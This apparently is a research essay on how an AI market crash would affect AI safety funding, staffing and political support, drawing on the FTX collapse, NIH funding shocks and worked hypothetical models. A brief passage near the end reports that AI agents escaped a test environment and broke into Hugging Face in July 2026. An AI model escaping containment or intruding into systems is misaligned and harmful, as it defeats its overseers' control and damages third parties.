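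Some donors are also reluctant to move money into other AI companies, particularly through funds that finance chip development, because it could speed up the technology they are trying to make safe. Owning any AI shares may also give donors a reason to play down AI's risks. Broad index funds would reduce both concerns, though they now hold a lot of AI stock too. Government bonds would protect donors better in a crash, but donors who switched would miss further gains in Anthropic's shares, which rose by more than a third between November 23 and December 4.

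## What happened to safety funding after the FTX collapse of 2022?

AI safety lost one of its largest donors in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its charity, the Future Fund, shut down. Falling share prices had also reduced the wealth behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest donor. These two shocks are the closest thing to a direct test of whether safety funding recovers from a sudden loss.

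### What the Future Fund gave and promised

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The Future Fund gave away FTX money to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It launched in late February 2022 and planned to give $100 million to $1 billion in its first year, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

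By mid-2022, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI accounted for 76 of them, worth $20 million. Sixty of those came through "regrantors", outsiders whom the fund had given their own grant budgets. The largest regrant, $5 million, went to Ought, a group building a research assistant from a language model. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mostly in AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the fund's AI safety grants had reached about $32 million by August.

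The money the fund was expected to give later may have been a bigger loss. If AI had kept its 15 percent share, the fund's planned range of giving would have provided $15 million to $150 million for AI in the first year. The higher figure is more than all the major AI safety donors together gave in 2022.

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned as FTX failed. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. Some grantees also had to return money. American bankruptcy law lets the administrators of a failed company reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before it filed and challenge gifts made earlier. FTX filed on November 11, and McAleese writes that many donations made after August 11 had to be returned. There seems to be no public total of the money that AI safety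 groups gave back.

These claims, known as clawbacks, could also affect groups that never repaid anything, because a cautious director would set the money aside instead of spending it. Open Philanthropy invited groups in this position to apply for replacement funding but did not offer to insure them against clawbacks.

FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, more than fifteen times what the Future Fund gave to AI safety. The grant figures below leave this investment out because it bought shares, and Anthropic kept the cash when FTX failed. FTX's administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors.

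### Open Philanthropy's pause and its higher bar

Open Philanthropy responded to FTX's collapse by pausing most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community building. It honoured existing grants and made exceptions for urgent requests. It expected many of the Future Fund's grantees to apply to it for funding, and the field had already been growing. Its own assets had also shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, although it said Meta made up less of its donors' wealth than some people assumed.

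The fall in share prices had already led Open Philanthropy to cut its planned 2022 giving to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Its total giving still rose, from roughly $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022.

The pause ended within about two months. To set a new bar for funding, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the grants it had made in the paused areas over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funds. A grant ranked above another if staff would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Staff then estimated how much they could spend each year if the available capital had to last 20 to 50 years, and set the bar at a point on the list that gave a sustainable budget with some room for growth.

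About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's spending on these grants clearly passed the new bar, and another 30 percent would have passed under certain conditions. Its best estimate was that 55 percent would have passed overall.

If investments earn 5 percent a year after inflation, $1 billion can pay out about $80 million a year for 20 years, or $55 million a year for 50, which is only about a third less. Open Philanthropy could have roughly doubled its spending and still had enough money for about 20 years, so it could instead have lost half of its remaining capital and kept up the same grants for that long.

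Open Philanthropy expected its budget in these areas to stay flat or grow, but it raised its standard for grants as more groups competed for the money. A project that would have won a grant in 2021 could be turned down in 2023 even if its donor was giving as much as before, and yearly funding totals would not show this.

Some effective altruists wanted Open Philanthropy to go further and raise its spending for a year or so, to keep good projects running until new donors arrived. Others replied that many of these projects might never find another donor, and that it would be better to give people three months of funding to help them move on. They disagreed partly about whether the fall in funding would be temporary.

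### Grants from 2021 to 2024

No single database covers all AI safety donors, so the table combines figures for the three largest in 2022. Open Philanthropy's 2022 figure comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which excludes policy work and tests of what models can do. Open Philanthropy's 2023 and 2024 figures come from McAleese, who counts work on reducing risks from advanced AI. The two methods give $43 million and $46 million for 2023, so switching between them probably doesn't distort the trend much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals, which Longterm Wiki copied from the fund's website, cover all causes, but about $30 million of its $33 million in 2023 went to AI safety.

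| Grants, in millions of dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, AI safety | No comparable figure | 62 | 46 | 64 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | 20 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| FTX Future Fund, AI safety | Did not exist | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | Unknown | 110 | 79 | 105 |

Total AI safety funding fell by 28 percent in 2023, and the loss of the FTX Future Fund's $32 million accounts for the whole drop. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, gave $16 million less to AI safety than in 2022, even though its giving to all causes grew to more than $750 million (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $17 million more, which offset that cut.

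A shortage of staff may be part of the reason. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, an October 2023 overview, reports that Open Philanthropy had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, which left too few people to decide where to spend the money it had.

By 2024 the total was within 5 percent of its 2022 peak, but the 2024 figure is uncertain. McAleese counted only $19.9 million in 2024 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about half of the total on the fund's website. Using his number would reduce the 2024 total to about $84 million. But the table leaves out new money from outside this small group of donors. McAleese lists $10 million from the US National Science Foundation (some of which Open Philanthropy had supplied), $9.9 million from OpenAI and $3 million from a fund set up by a group of AI companies. With these added, the 2024 total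 is well above the 2022 peak if the website's figure is right, or slightly below it if McAleese's is.

Recent grant data can wrongly suggest a lasting collapse in funding, as Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 show. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, written before the year ended, projected $10.8 million in technical grants outside evaluations, 83 percent less than in 2022. McAleese later counted $64 million for AI safety as a whole, and Coefficient Giving's own total for 2024 is $168 million. The totals differ partly because they use different definitions and partly because donors publish many grants months after making them.

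### Did the old level return?

Funding returned to its 2022 peak in 2024, or in 2025 by the more cautious count. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone committed more than three times the table's 2022 total.

How funding in 2023 compares with the years before FTX's donations depends on the base year. McAleese cites an estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Funding in 2023 was still well above that level after adjusting for inflation. The comparison with 2021 is less certain because Open Philanthropy's AI safety total for that year is missing, and the year included some unusually large gifts. An anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Open Philanthropy recorded the full $11 million of a five-year grant to a Berkeley research centre. AI safety funding may therefore have been lower in 2023 than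 in 2021. Open Philanthropy's grants for training people and building organisations to work on catastrophic risks, including risks other than AI, tripled in 2022 and were still about twice their 2021 level in 2023.

Funding hardly followed a steady trend before the Future Fund. Estimates of $9 million for 2017 and the figure above for 2019 imply growth of about $15 million a year. At that rate, funding would have reached $118 million in 2024, about an eighth more than the table's total, but two rough estimates by different people are a weak basis for a trend.

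The shortfall from what people had expected was much larger than the drop in actual grants. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that FTX's collapse removed several hundred million dollars a year from the funding that effective altruists had been counting on across all their causes. Someone who had planned a career or an organisation around that money could lose a great deal even though grants soon recovered.

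### Which losses are documented?

The best-documented losses from FTX's collapse are outside AI safety. Kahn reports that the news organisation ProPublica had received only the first part of a $5 million grant from another of Bankman-Fried's foundations when the remaining payments were put on hold. Nobody seems to have followed up the Future Fund's 76 AI grants to find out which projects closed or which researchers left the field. Many recipients were individuals, who can give up a research career without anyone recording it.

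The evidence from other funders is indirect. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, often to individuals, paid out 327 between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). By September 2023 it expected a shortfall of $450,000 a month, partly because Open Philanthropy was changing how it supported the fund. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme with about $5 million to give, received around 600 applications. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers who had previously lacked good projects were now short of money.

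The field's growth also contributed to this shortage. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* cites rough estimates that the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers grew from about 20 in 2016 to 300 in September 2022. With that many more people looking for grants, money could have become scarce even if the Future Fund had survived.

The field also lost a way of finding new people. The FTX Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors, and said it wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects the regrantors chose. Five new grantmaking groups appeared in 2023, including one that used regrantors, but four together committed less than $10 million. The Future Fund's regrantors had given out $31 million in about four months. Small, speculative grants may therefore have taken longer to recover than total funding.

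### How much does the recovery prove?

Open Philanthropy's grants come closest to providing a test for hysteresis, because Meta's share price, one of their drivers, fell and then recovered. The price dropped by about three-quarters between September 2021 and early November 2022, and passed its old high in January 2024. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants fell from $62 million to $46 million and were back at $64 million in 2024. If the share price caused the drop, the grants recovered when the price did. But three yearly figures can't establish this, especially when one large grant can change a year's total, and Open Philanthropy's total spending kept rising while Meta's shares were falling.

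FTX's wealth never came back, so the absence of its donations isn't hysteresis. Other donors made up for the loss, possibly because of a sudden rise in interest in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The following April, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, about four times what the Future Fund had given to AI safety. Longview Philanthropy knew of another $20 million to $100 million in donations that might reach the field in 2024 as interest grew. The recovery may only mean that this new interest outweighed the damage from FTX's collapse.

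Biosecurity offers a rough comparison, because it lost the same donor but gained much less from ChatGPT. By mid-2022 the Future Fund had given $30 million to biosecurity and preparations for surviving catastrophes, more than it had given to AI. In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity, the same amount the Future Fund had provided in about four months. Its commitments then grew rapidly, to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Biosecurity funding may also have recovered more slowly because public interest in pandemics faded after COVID-19.

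A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) said that three groups working on other catastrophic risks had also shrunk, but didn't say whether FTX's collapse was the reason. Together with the biosecurity figures, this suggests that AI safety funding might have recovered more slowly without the boom in AI.

Still, funding probably wouldn't have fallen further without the boom. By early 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, already expected its spending in these areas to stay flat or grow, citing its remaining capital and the number of good projects. ChatGPT may have made the later growth much faster.

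An AI bust would affect more sources of safety funding at once than the FTX collapse did. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, and its failure left the safety teams inside AI companies largely untouched. McAleese estimates that four of these companies were contributing about $32 million a year to safety research, as much as the Future Fund gave in 2022. In an AI bust, that money could fall at the same time as donations.

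The Future Fund also provided less than a third of the recorded money in 2022, the only year it existed. The field lost its second-largest donor that year, but its largest still had money to spare. It has never lost its largest donor, Coefficient Giving, which now provides most of the money from major donors.

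## What would a funding fall do to safety researchers, organisations and political support?

AI safety grants recovered within about two years of FTX's collapse, but nobody recorded how many researchers had left the field by then. Funding can recover without restoring the field's capacity, meaning the trained people, organisations, computing power and grantmakers that turn money into research.

The capacity to train safety researchers takes time to build. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, grew out of a side project at Stanford that Coefficient Giving first funded in 2019 with a $250,000 grant. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If a bust closed a programme like this, the number of working researchers would hardly change that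 year, but a shortage would appear later, perhaps after funding had recovered.

Nobody has measured how AI safety groups respond to a funding cut. The best evidence comes from American biomedical research, where one agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), dominates funding and keeps detailed records of its grants.

### After the NIH's budget doubled

The NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 66 percent increase after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. The government then almost froze the budget, and by 2007 inflation had reduced what it could buy by 10.9 percent. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a 2008 article by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the consequences.

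They compare hiring researchers to buying machines. A company that wants to produce more buys extra machines, but once it has enough, it only replaces the ones that wear out. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and loses 50, or 5%, a year. To grow to 1,100 in one year, it has to hire 150 people. If its budget then stays level, it needs to hire only 55 the next year to replace those who leave. Recruitment drops by almost two-thirds although nobody has cut funding, just as the people who started training during the boom begin to look for jobs.

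Something similar happened in biomedicine. Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH cut new awards by 20 percent, but applications rose because researchers afraid of losing their laboratories applied more often. By 2007 successful applicants submitted about two proposals for every award. The NIH also cut the number of lead scientists in its own laboratories by 9 percent. Postdocs, the recently trained researchers whose numbers had grown rapidly while the NIH budget doubled, bore much of the burden.

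Freeman and Van Reenen's figures show the budget rising 66 percent and then falling 10.9 percent, which left it nearly 50 percent larger than in 1998. That contradicts their claim that the squeeze "largely undid" the earlier increase. Young biomedical researchers had a career crisis while funding was still far above its pre-boom level. AI safety researchers could have one too, even if donors only stopped increasing their grants. Coefficient's AI commitments are on course to nearly triple this year, and the people this money draws into training will need jobs in 2028 or 2029.

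The doubling also suggests that the last money to arrive in a boom may add little capacity, since the number of American biomedical papers kept growing steadily but no faster than before. When funding grows faster than a field can train people, some of it goes into higher costs, so losing that money might do less harm than the size of the cut suggests.

### When a laboratory's grant runs out

In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) studied much shorter funding gaps. The NIH's standard research grant, the R01, lasts four or five years and generally lets a scientist run an independent laboratory. When the NIH renews an R01, the new money can arrive late, for example because of a government shutdown. Tham used spending records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose renewals came more than 30 days late with laboratories that had no such gap. All of them eventually got their renewals,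 so the comparison excludes rejected projects.

Laboratories with only one R01 spent 52 percent less than laboratories whose funding was not interrupted over the 16 months around the gap, and 96 percent less in the worst month. Most of the reduction was in payments to staff. Their spending caught up about nine months after the old grant expired. Laboratories with more than one R01 kept their spending stable, apparently because they could pay people from another grant.

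The NIH doesn't delay renewals at random, and may give priority to scientists it thinks are better. Tham also couldn't see universities' own funding, so some staff who disappeared from the grant records may have kept their jobs. The estimated effect on publications was too uncertain to show whether the gaps reduced research output.

Economists have since followed laboratory staff through earnings and tax records. In laboratories with a single R01 grant, a funding delay of more than 30 days made staff about 40 percent (3 percentage points) more likely to stop working in the United States. Roughly half of the additional people who stopped seem to have left the country permanently. Most staff stayed and the laboratories got their money, but a gap of months ended some people's American research careers.

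A small AI safety group that depends on one donor may be more exposed than a university laboratory that depends on one NIH R01 grant. The university can sometimes give a graduate student a teaching job until the next grant arrives, an option an independent nonprofit usually lacks.

### When cancelled funding comes back

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled or withheld billions of dollars of research funding, and later restored part of it. Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees by the news site STAT, which found that 35 percent had got all their funding back after cuts, 26 percent had got some back and 27 percent had got none back.

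*Some researchers say restored federal funding is too little, too late* (Riddle, 2026) reports from the Harvard laboratory of Sean Eddy, whose software biologists around the world use to compare DNA and protein sequences. Eddy had more than a dozen people working for him when the NIH ended his grant, and he has had to let almost all of them go. He calls this "something on the order of a 10-year hit" and doesn't expect to rebuild even if the money returns. He is 60 and had planned to work with his team for another ten years. A 35-year-old might start again after the same loss. This matters for AI safety because the field has grown so quickly that it probably has few researchers close to retirement.

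Eddy's laboratory is one case, and a reporter looking for lasting damage would naturally choose a bad one. But Times Higher Education's *US science budgets have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?* describes a wider problem. Scott Delaney, who lost his job at Harvard and now helps track cancelled grants, estimates that "probably thousands" of people are out of work even though Congress preserved the science budgets.

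Younger scientists may leave before they ever run a laboratory. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine soon after the changes began. Barely half thought they were likely to remain in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. These are intentions, and some respondents will stay after all. They were also reacting to a government that had turned against much of their work. A fall in AI share prices would not suggest to safety researchers that funders had turned against their work, although a foundation's decision to abandon AI safety altogether might.

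### Who would hand out the money?

Funders also need staff to distribute restored money. Halfway through the 2026 budget year, the NIH had committed only about 15 percent of the $38 billion it had for grants and contracts, according to the University of Washington's *Halfway through the fiscal year, NIH lags on grantmaking schedule* (2026). A 43-day government shutdown was partly responsible, but the agency had also lost thousands of staff. HealthDay's *Drop in NIH funding delays thousands of studies* reports that one NIH institute warned it might leave as much as $500 million unspent because it had too few people to process grants.

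AI safety has a similar shortage without having had a bust. In March 2026, a former Coefficient grantmaker made a rough, 20-minute estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 under a broader definition. If the smaller group directs $1 billion this year, that averages $17 million to $33 million each. Coefficient told applicants in the spring that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that if it hired one fewer, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

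Coefficient had two to two and a half times as many programme staff at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2022. Its AI commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. It closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff to find founders for new organisations.

One sceptic doubted that grantmakers are so hard to find, pointing out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two at a time who move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. If that works, a foundation could replace lost grantmakers quickly. Coefficient replied that starting new organisations takes far more time than responding to applications. But it also said that some of its successful grantmakers had come straight from university and moved large sums within 18 months, and that the number of experienced managers limited how many more it could hire.

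A fall in funding would ease this shortage at first, because the same people would have less money to distribute. The shortage would return in the recovery if foundations had dismissed their grantmakers and had to recruit and train new ones. Foundations would resume renewing grants to well-known organisations first. Small grants to unknown people, like the one that started MATS, would probably take longer to resume, because they depend most on a grantmaker's judgement.

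### A two-year cut, worked through

A hypothetical example shows how far capacity can lag behind money. A field has 1,000 researchers, and in a normal year 100 leave and groups hire 100 others. Funding then halves for two years and returns to its old level at the start of year 3.

During the cut, groups stop hiring and lose 30 percent of their staff at the start of each year, through layoffs and ordinary departures. That leaves 700 researchers in year 1 and 490 in year 2. Half the old budget pays for only 500, so the groups spend reserves worth about two and a half months of their normal costs.

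When funding returns, a fifth of the 510 missing researchers come back. Groups can train one new person a year for every five researchers, while a tenth of the staff still leave each year. The field therefore has 641 researchers in year 3 and grows by 10 percent a year after that, reaching 1,000 again in year 8. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Researchers in year 2 | Researchers in year 3 | Back to 1,000 |
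|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 490 | 641 | Year 8 |
| Nobody who left returns | 490 | 539 | Year 10 |
| Groups train three people for every ten researchers | 490 | 690 | Year 6 |
| Reserves of about seven months; staff falls 15 percent a year | 723 | 850 | Year 5 |

In the first case, the two-year cut leaves the field short of people for seven years. The missing money would have paid for 1,000 researcher-years of work, but the field loses about 1,900, more than half of them after funding has recovered. Another four and a half months of reserves would shorten the shortage to four years.

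The example counts a new recruit as equal to someone with ten years' experience, so it overstates how complete the recovery would be. It also leaves out changes in pay. A field with money for 1,000 researchers but only 641 to employ could raise salaries and recruit faster than the example assumes.

All four cases end in full recovery, so they show persistence, not hysteresis. The field would stay at 592 permanently if groups could train only enough people to replace those who left. A more plausible danger is that donors would react to the shortage of people. In year 3, more than a third of the budget can't be spent because there are too few people to hire. Donors who conclude that the field can't use the money might move it elsewhere, and funding would then fall to match the field's reduced capacity. The same kind of feedback kept the market in its low state in the earlier worked example.

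The example is close to the real field in size. One estimate put the number of full-time AI safety staff at 400 in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, 600 of whom did technical work. A Coefficient grantmaker thinks the recent figures are too low. If a bust removed 51 percent of the 1,100, as in the example, about 540 would remain, still more than in 2022.

### What could reduce the damage?

AI companies would also lay people off in a bust. Some would have worked on safety, and others on training the companies' models. They would need much less training than a new graduate, so a safety group that could hire them might recover faster than any case in the table. But most groups would be short of money at that time, so donors with cash could make a large difference by paying for these hires during the slump. When the AI companies recovered, they would probably try to hire the same people back.

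Computing power would become cheaper if data centres had spare capacity to rent. This would help most groups only a little, because salaries are their largest cost. If a group spends a fifth of its budget on computing and the price halves, it could do about 56 percent of its old work on half its old income, instead of 50 percent. Groups that run large experiments would benefit more.

Automation could have a much larger effect on how quickly safety research recovers. Coefficient reported in its spring recruitment that many employees of frontier AI companies expected AI to do all of the companies' research and development within a year or two. If AI could also do most safety research, a group that had lost half its staff could replace much of their work by buying more computing time. Research capacity would then return almost as quickly as funding. People would still have to choose the problems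 and judge whether the results were right, particularly in research on whether AI systems can be trusted. A few experienced people would therefore matter more than the total number of researchers, and if a bust drove them out, the damage would be harder to repair than one would expect from the number of staff lost.

Multi-year grants and multiple funders already give some protection. The three-year grant to Epoch AI would outlast the two-year cut in the example if the donor had the money to pay it. Tham found that a second grant kept a laboratory's spending stable, but grants from two donors who both hold AI shares would not be independent in the way that two NIH grants were. Freeman and Van Reenen propose adding a little to every research grant in good years and requiring universities to save the extra in a fund that supports researchers when budgets level off. AI safety donors could do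 the same for nonprofits.

Finally, a smaller safety field might be enough if AI advanced more slowly. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, guessed in 2024 that a 50 percent fall in AI share prices might push back his forecasts for transformative AI by a couple of years. The field in the example loses 1,900 researcher-years, or 1.9 years of work by the whole field at full strength. If both guesses are right, the delay would roughly make up for the lost safety research.

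Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects less of a delay. His *Bubble Politics*, published after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, argues that the companies nearest the frontier would be hit less hard than others, that many of their researchers are "missionaries not mercenaries", and that they had already secured most of their computing power for the next few years. If he is right, safety research would lose ground to AI development. No hyperscaler is known to have cut its plans in the days after the November 2026 market falls, which supports Leicht in one respect, but those falls were too short to slow anyone's research.

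### Would a crash discredit the people who gave warnings?

The AI safety field could lose political support as well as money and staff. Governments fund AI safety institutes and can require companies to test their models, and both depend on politicians believing that AI is important.

Todd expected a crash to damage that belief. People who had warned loudly about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and new laws would be harder to pass for some years. He thought this reaction would be mistaken, since a fall in share prices would hardly change his view of how much work the risks deserve. He also described a possible spiral in which cancelled projects and hostile press coverage lower morale, causing quarrels within the field and then more hostile coverage.

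Leicht gives a more detailed reason to expect this. Specialists in frontier AI policy earned their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than officials expected. To persuade those officials, they repeatedly cited the most impressive test results and investment figures. If investment then collapsed, officials could reread the specialists' old memos and think the prediction had failed, even if the technology was still improving. Safety policy would be especially vulnerable because neither American party is naturally inclined to support it. In Leicht's account, the right tends to dislike regulation, and the left tends to distrust Silicon Valley's claims about how powerful AI will be.

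Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns to restrict AI companies, thinks a crash would be the best opportunity to do so. Ellen expects that executives would be distracted and short of money, the press would turn on them, and they would lose influence over politicians. For a short time, a coalition of environmentalists, artists, workers and people worried about AI safety could win limits on computing power, rules against taking data without permission, and stronger product liability. Ellen wrote in 2025 that AI safety specialists were badly placed to use this opportunity because so many had taken positions inside institutions, where they advised on making AI safe and assumed it would soon be very capable.

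These predictions overlap more than they seem to. Ellen concedes that rules aimed specifically at artificial general intelligence would be harder to pass, because the public would doubt that it was coming. Leicht agrees that a crash would strengthen anti-technology campaigns, but he regards this as a threat to sensible policy. They disagree mainly about whether broad restrictions on AI companies would reduce the most serious risks. A limit on computing power might, since it would apply to any large model. Rules about artists' data seem less likely to stop a company from building a dangerous system, unless they made large models too expensive to develop.

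### What has happened since

No AI crash has lasted long enough to test any of this. Leicht wrote that officials were already asking what GPT-5 being a "flop" meant, the kind of doubt he feared. Safety funding did not suffer, and Coefficient has sharply increased its AI commitments since. But AI investment also kept rising, so the disappointment over GPT-5 was a much weaker test than a collapse would be.

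People who warn about AI can now point to events in 2026 that make a better case than investment figures. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A fall in share prices would not change what happened, and officials could take both events seriously without believing a forecast. Todd and Leicht both wrote before these events, and their argument now applies best to advocates who still rely mainly on predictions of rapid growth.

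Incidents could still lose their political effect after a crash. Officials might treat a break-in by an AI agent as an ordinary security failure by a struggling company. If the company then failed, they might assume the danger was over, even though another company could buy and run its models.

Public opposition has also grown without a crash. Voters backed nearly all the data-centre restrictions on the ballot in November, when the companies building the centres were spending more than ever. Ellen was right that a broad group of people would support restrictions on the industry, but these voters did so without waiting for it to weaken. The measures limit where companies may build and do nothing directly about how they test their models, though they could still slow AI development if enough places adopted them.

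President Trump responded to the market fall of November 5 by declaring his support for AI, which counts somewhat against Ellen. Ellen had become less confident of a crash before Trump took office, because of the incoming administration's ties to technology investors. By April 2025 Ellen again thought a crash likely, and a reader objected that the American government would prop up AI companies if they needed it. Trump's statement after one bad day doesn't show what the government would do if companies were failing and pension savers had lost money. Some politicians might then want to punish the industry while others tried to rescue it.

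A crash would probably weaken organised support for safeguards as well as opposition to them. For example, Public First Action received a gift from Anthropic, whose value would fall with the rest of the industry. Ellen's proposed coalition would depend less on industry money, because environmental groups and unions have their own members and donors.

To prepare for a crash, Todd suggests saying publicly that one is possible and being more careful not to exaggerate what AI will do in the short term. Leicht thinks it is too late for that, because sceptics treat each new qualification as an admission that the boom is over. Leicht instead recommends that people who made very confident claims keep quiet for a while if a crash comes. Their silence would be harmful if another serious incident happened during the slump, when officials would need advice from people who understood it. Advocates who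 base their case on what existing systems have already done would have less to retract, and so less reason to keep quiet.
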